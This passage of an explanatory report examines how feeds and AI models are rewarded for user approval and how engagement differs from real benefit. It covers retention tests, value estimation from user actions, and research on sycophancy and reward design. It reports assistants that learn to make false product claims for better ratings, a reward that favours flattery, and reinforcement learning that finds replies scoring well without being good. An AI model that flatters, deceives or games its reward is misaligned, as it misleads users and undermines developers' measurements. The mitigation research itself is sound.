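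Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about single items. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That is poor for judging one post, but it still helps a feed choose among many. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the post with the highest prediction out of ten will on average score about 0.3 standard deviations (0.2 × 1.54) above the survey mean. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some topics or users than for others, so they may need extra surveys where it does badly.

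The wording also changes the answers. Participants had seen significant differences between how people answer when asked if they like a post and when asked if it is good for the world. The participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Most of its options are superlatives, which leaves more room to separate decent videos from excellent ones.

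A company can also choose a survey question because it gives convenient answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have tested different wordings to find questions whose answers correlate with their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way can't serve as independent evidence that the quality scores are right. Satisfaction can also rise when nothing has improved. In their 2022 review of recommender systems, Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that controls with no effect can still make users more satisfied.

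### Retention as an objective

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues have since provided some for short periods in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that already used data on recent behaviour raised its accuracy in predicting a next-day visit from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video matched the user's interests, or was worth their time, made no significant difference.

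The team then trained a model to predict answers to the new question and used it in ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, or about one extra session for every 3,300. Users also skipped less and reported fewer posts. The published table lists only statistically significant changes, so it may leave out measures that didn't change.

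Fourteen days may be too short to show even whether a change will raise or lower engagement in the long run. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of the comparison group. In both cases, a two-week test would probably have favoured the ranking that promoted more low-quality content.

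Long experiments are expensive and a ranking formula may have hundreds of terms, so a platform can test only a few sets of weights this way. Existing logs cover many more sets, but they mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users. As a rough guide, workshop participants thought that actions showing effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking or following, tend to matter more for retention.

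Asking about return visits doesn't account for habit either, since someone who opens an app every night and wishes she didn't can truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. Developers could aim for well-being directly, but ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a change of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 2 × 2.80²/0.05², or 6,300, answers per version, and detecting a change of 0.01 takes about 157,000. One platform advised choosing a narrower aim because it had found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general well-being was very hard.

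### Estimating value from a trusted signal

Developers can also estimate value from logs of ordinary actions, as Milli and colleagues did in 2021 for Twitter's notifications. Their method uses everything a user did with a notification to calculate the probability that the user valued it. The method needs an anchor, which is one action whose meaning the developers trust. The team chose clicking "See less often", which they took as a sure sign that the user didn't value the notification.

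In an invented example, the platform sends some notifications at random and lets its algorithm choose the others. Users click 35% of the random ones and 50% of the chosen ones. The team assumes that users value none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. The click rate for notifications users don't value is therefore 35%, and the rate for valued ones must be 65% to bring the average for the chosen ones to 50%. Under these assumptions, users value 65% of the chosen notifications they click.

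Now suppose that 1.4% of the users who click a chosen notification also press "See less often". All of them must come from the 35% who didn't value it, so dissatisfied clickers press the button 1.4/35 = 4% of the time. If only 0.4% of the users who click and then reply press it, then 0.4/4 = 10% of them were dissatisfied and 90% valued the notification. In general,

P(valued) = 1 − (share of users who press the button)/(share of dissatisfied users who press it)

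The same calculation works for retweets, video views or any other action, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. Developers can also repeat it when behaviour changes. For example, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of value when Twitter began to play videos automatically.

The method relies on three assumptions about the anchor. Whether a user presses it must depend on whether they valued the notification, whatever else they did. The press must come last, so that it doesn't cause any of the other actions. And a press must be equally strong evidence of whether the user valued the notification, whatever they did beforehand.

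The developers must also know which other actions make users more likely to press "See less often". Twitter users were more likely to press it after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they needed to read the tweet first. When the team left this link out of the model, most actions looked like evidence that users did not value the notification. The table shows the estimated probability that users valued a notification, given each action. Before any action, the estimate was 50%.

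| Action | Link left out | Link included |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The figure for replies looks too high, because anger also makes people reply. The model assumes that a dissatisfied user who replies is as likely to press the button as one who only clicks. If angry users tend to argue instead of pressing it, the model will count many of their replies as signs of value.

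The estimate also depends on the assumption that users value none of the random notifications. If they valued a fifth of them, the click rates in the example would imply that 75% of clicked notifications were valued, not 65%. A worse problem arises if the algorithm has been choosing notifications to get clicks, because some of the extra clicks then come from clickbait and the method counts them as evidence of value. The team acknowledges this risk and calls the step a heuristic. They checked that the estimates looked reasonable, but didn't test whether ranking by them made users better off.

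### Rating after the consequences

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest showing raters the advice's consequences before they rate it.

They tested this with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks about three models whose features only the assistant can see, then decides whether to buy one. A language model simulates the outcome, such as the customer finding that the television lacks 8K. A simulated rater who knows both outcomes then compares two such conversations. False claims no longer help the assistant in this comparison, because the outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on what the assistant promised.

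The team scored the customer's real utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of rating, but utility fell below zero with ordinary ratings and rose with ratings given after the outcome.

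Next, 200 people each used one of two trained assistants in the same kind of task. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy something. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
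| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate ratings would not have detected a difference between the two assistants, because the gap of 0.05 is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.28.

Shopping is an easy case, because a table of features shows whether a product was suitable. For the woman who wanted to email her department, the simulator would have to predict how her colleagues would react. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, since its replies don't affect them. But the simulator can still be consistently wrong. If it overestimates how well colleagues receive brave emails, the assistant will learn to recommend them. People in the study who bought nothing also received no new information, so an assistant could avoid bad ratings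 by talking customers out of good purchases. The high average utility suggests that this wasn't common.

A company with real users can ask them a week later instead of simulating the outcome, though fewer will answer and other events during the week add noise.

### Caps and minimum standards

Developers may still want some reward for approval, since people reasonably prefer a pleasant assistant. But in a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for any loss of helpfulness. To prevent this, developers can stop counting approval above a certain level, or they can set a minimum standard for helpfulness and use approval only to choose among the replies that meet it. This invented example uses scores out of 10.

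| Reply | Helpfulness | Approval | Sum | Sum with approval capped at 6 | Approval, if helpfulness is at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 8 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| Warm and correct | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Flattering and wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 | 11 | Rejected |

The plain sum picks the flattering reply, while the cap and the minimum standard both pick the warm, correct one.

One drawback of a minimum standard is that extra helpfulness doesn't count once a reply passes, so a reply with 7 for helpfulness and 10 for approval beats one with 9 and 6. With the cap, the more helpful reply wins by 15 to 13. Neither rule works if the helpfulness score is wrong. The flattering reply would win under the minimum standard and tie for first under the cap if the reward model gave it 8 for helpfulness.

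The evidence for such rules comes mostly from feeds. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, which amounts to capping their weight at zero. In the 14-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues, every video with a predicted chance above 76% of a "likely to return" answer got the same boost. Videos below 38% moved down, and those in between stayed where they were. The test had no version with an uncapped boost, so it can't show how much the cap contributed. For assistants, Meta's limit on win rates has a similar purpose, and counting hearts only when a reply is helpful was still a proposal when Han and colleagues described it.

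### Rewards with visible parts

A cap on approval limits the reward for clarity as well as flattery, because a single approval score doesn't show which one raised it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, split the reward into parts that developers can inspect. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 kinds of behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A model scores each reply on the relevant behaviours, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

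The researchers estimated the starting weights by asking language models to rank replies using the constitution as a guide, then finding the weights that best predicted the rankings. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. This preference would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see it and make the weight negative. Developers can also prevent the problem by requiring the weight on every undesirable behaviour to be zero or below.

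An assistant may agree with a user who is right, so the team scored sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, generating new replies and checking whether the assistant's judgement changed.

To test the penalty, the researchers told the assistant that the user liked or disliked a text and asked it to rate the text on a five-point scale. Training with a stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models tested. The same was true for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. A gap remained, partly because the sycophancy scores contained errors.

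A rubric can't directly control behaviour it leaves out. Without an item for needless goodbyes, it might not have stopped Meta's assistant from saying "bye". Gaebler and colleagues also trained only on the best of a fixed set of replies. Reinforcement learning would be much more likely to find replies that score well without being good, and they leave open how well the rubric would work in that case.

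### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaces human approval entirely with a reward based on the Bayesian truth serum, a 2004 scoring rule for getting honest answers when nobody can check them. The rule gives a higher score to an answer that is more common than the respondents predicted.

In their version, a user presses a view on a true-or-false question, and the model writes a group of responses. Each contains an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer. The main part of the score is

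ln(actual share giving this answer/predicted share)

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. Seven of ten responses agree with the user and three correctly say "false", but every response includes a prediction that only two would say "false". "False" earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "true" earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, so the reward favours the honest answer, which would have lost a majority vote. The other part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and dropping it in the experiments removed the benefit entirely.

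On the team's benchmark, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure after training, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that need correct answers for training had comparable results, but the truth serum used much more computing power.

The method encourages a model to report what it believes, so it can't correct a mistaken belief. Mytsyk and colleagues proved their results under assumptions about how a model forms beliefs, and the main tests used questions with two possible answers. A question like "Should I send this email?" has no answer key, and the best reply may be to ask what happened in the meeting. A truth serum could therefore protect accuracy while another part of the reward measures benefit.

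### What companies say they optimise for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return. Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy. Meta has said engagement is the goal for its character chatbots. For Facebook videos, it describes predicted interest as one input to ranking and reports gains in both engagement and retention.

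These statements describe the companies' aims but not the weights in their rewards, and the weights can contradict the aims. Sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings despite a written principle against flattery. OpenAI and Meta both still use retention as a measure of success, so neither has fully separated benefit from use. An outsider would need to know which measures can block a launch when the others look good.

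### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has to choose between two styles of reply. Across 100,000 replies in each style, users like 12% of the replies in style A and 9% of those in style B. A week later, the developer asks a random sample of users whether the reply helped them. 400 people answer for each style, and 50% say yes for A and 62% for B.

| | Style A | Style B | Difference, B minus A | 95% interval |
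|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 12% | 9% | −3 points | −3.3 to −2.7 |
| Said it had helped | 50% | 62% | +12 points | +5 to +19 |

The like gap is 22 standard errors from zero, while the benefit gap is only 3.4. But the developer wants to know which style helps more, and likes are evidence of that only if more likes mean more help, which the survey suggests isn't true here.

The likes could still count as a reason for doubt. Suppose that, before the survey, they led the developer to expect A to help 3 points more than B, give or take a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance, which is 1/25 for the expectation and 1/12.1 for the survey. The combined estimate is

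(−3/25 + 12/12.1)/(1/25 + 1/12.1) ≈ 7 points in favour of B

with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The probability that A really helps more is then below 1%. If likes have some value of their own, because people enjoy the replies, A gains 3 likes per hundred replies and loses 12 cases of help. A like would have to be worth more than four times as much as being helped for A to come out ahead.

Non-response is a more serious threat than sampling error. If a share r of the users asked replied, and everyone else favours B by g points, the true gap is

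12r + g(1 − r)

Setting this to zero shows how strongly the people who didn't answer would have to favour A to cancel B's lead.

| Response rate | Lead for A needed among non-respondents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 48 points |
| 50% | 12 points |
| 20% | 3 points |

At an 80% response rate the result is very hard to overturn, but at 20% a small difference among the users who didn't answer would be enough to overturn it. The result is most likely to mislead if the style itself changes who answers. If B helped only half of its users, but 49% of the helped users answered and 30% of the others did, the survey would show that B helped 49/79 = 62%. This could happen even if A and B had similar overall response rates.

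The developer should therefore choose B if the response rate was high, and otherwise follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer before launching B widely. The larger number of likes is not a good reason to choose A in either case.

### A checklist for reviewers

- Ask the team to define benefit in one sentence, including who judges it and when.
- List what else could cause the rewarded action, then read the highest-scoring replies for signs of it.
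- Check how many different users the data come from, what share of those asked responded, and whether either figure differs between versions.
- Make sure that at least one measure in the launch decision played no part in training.
- Compare the length of the test with the time that harm or dependence would take to appear.
- Look separately at the users and requests for which a bad reply would do the most damage.
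- Have the team write down, before the test, which measure decides if approval and benefit disagree.
- After launch, keep a random group on the old version and repeat the benefit survey with new users.
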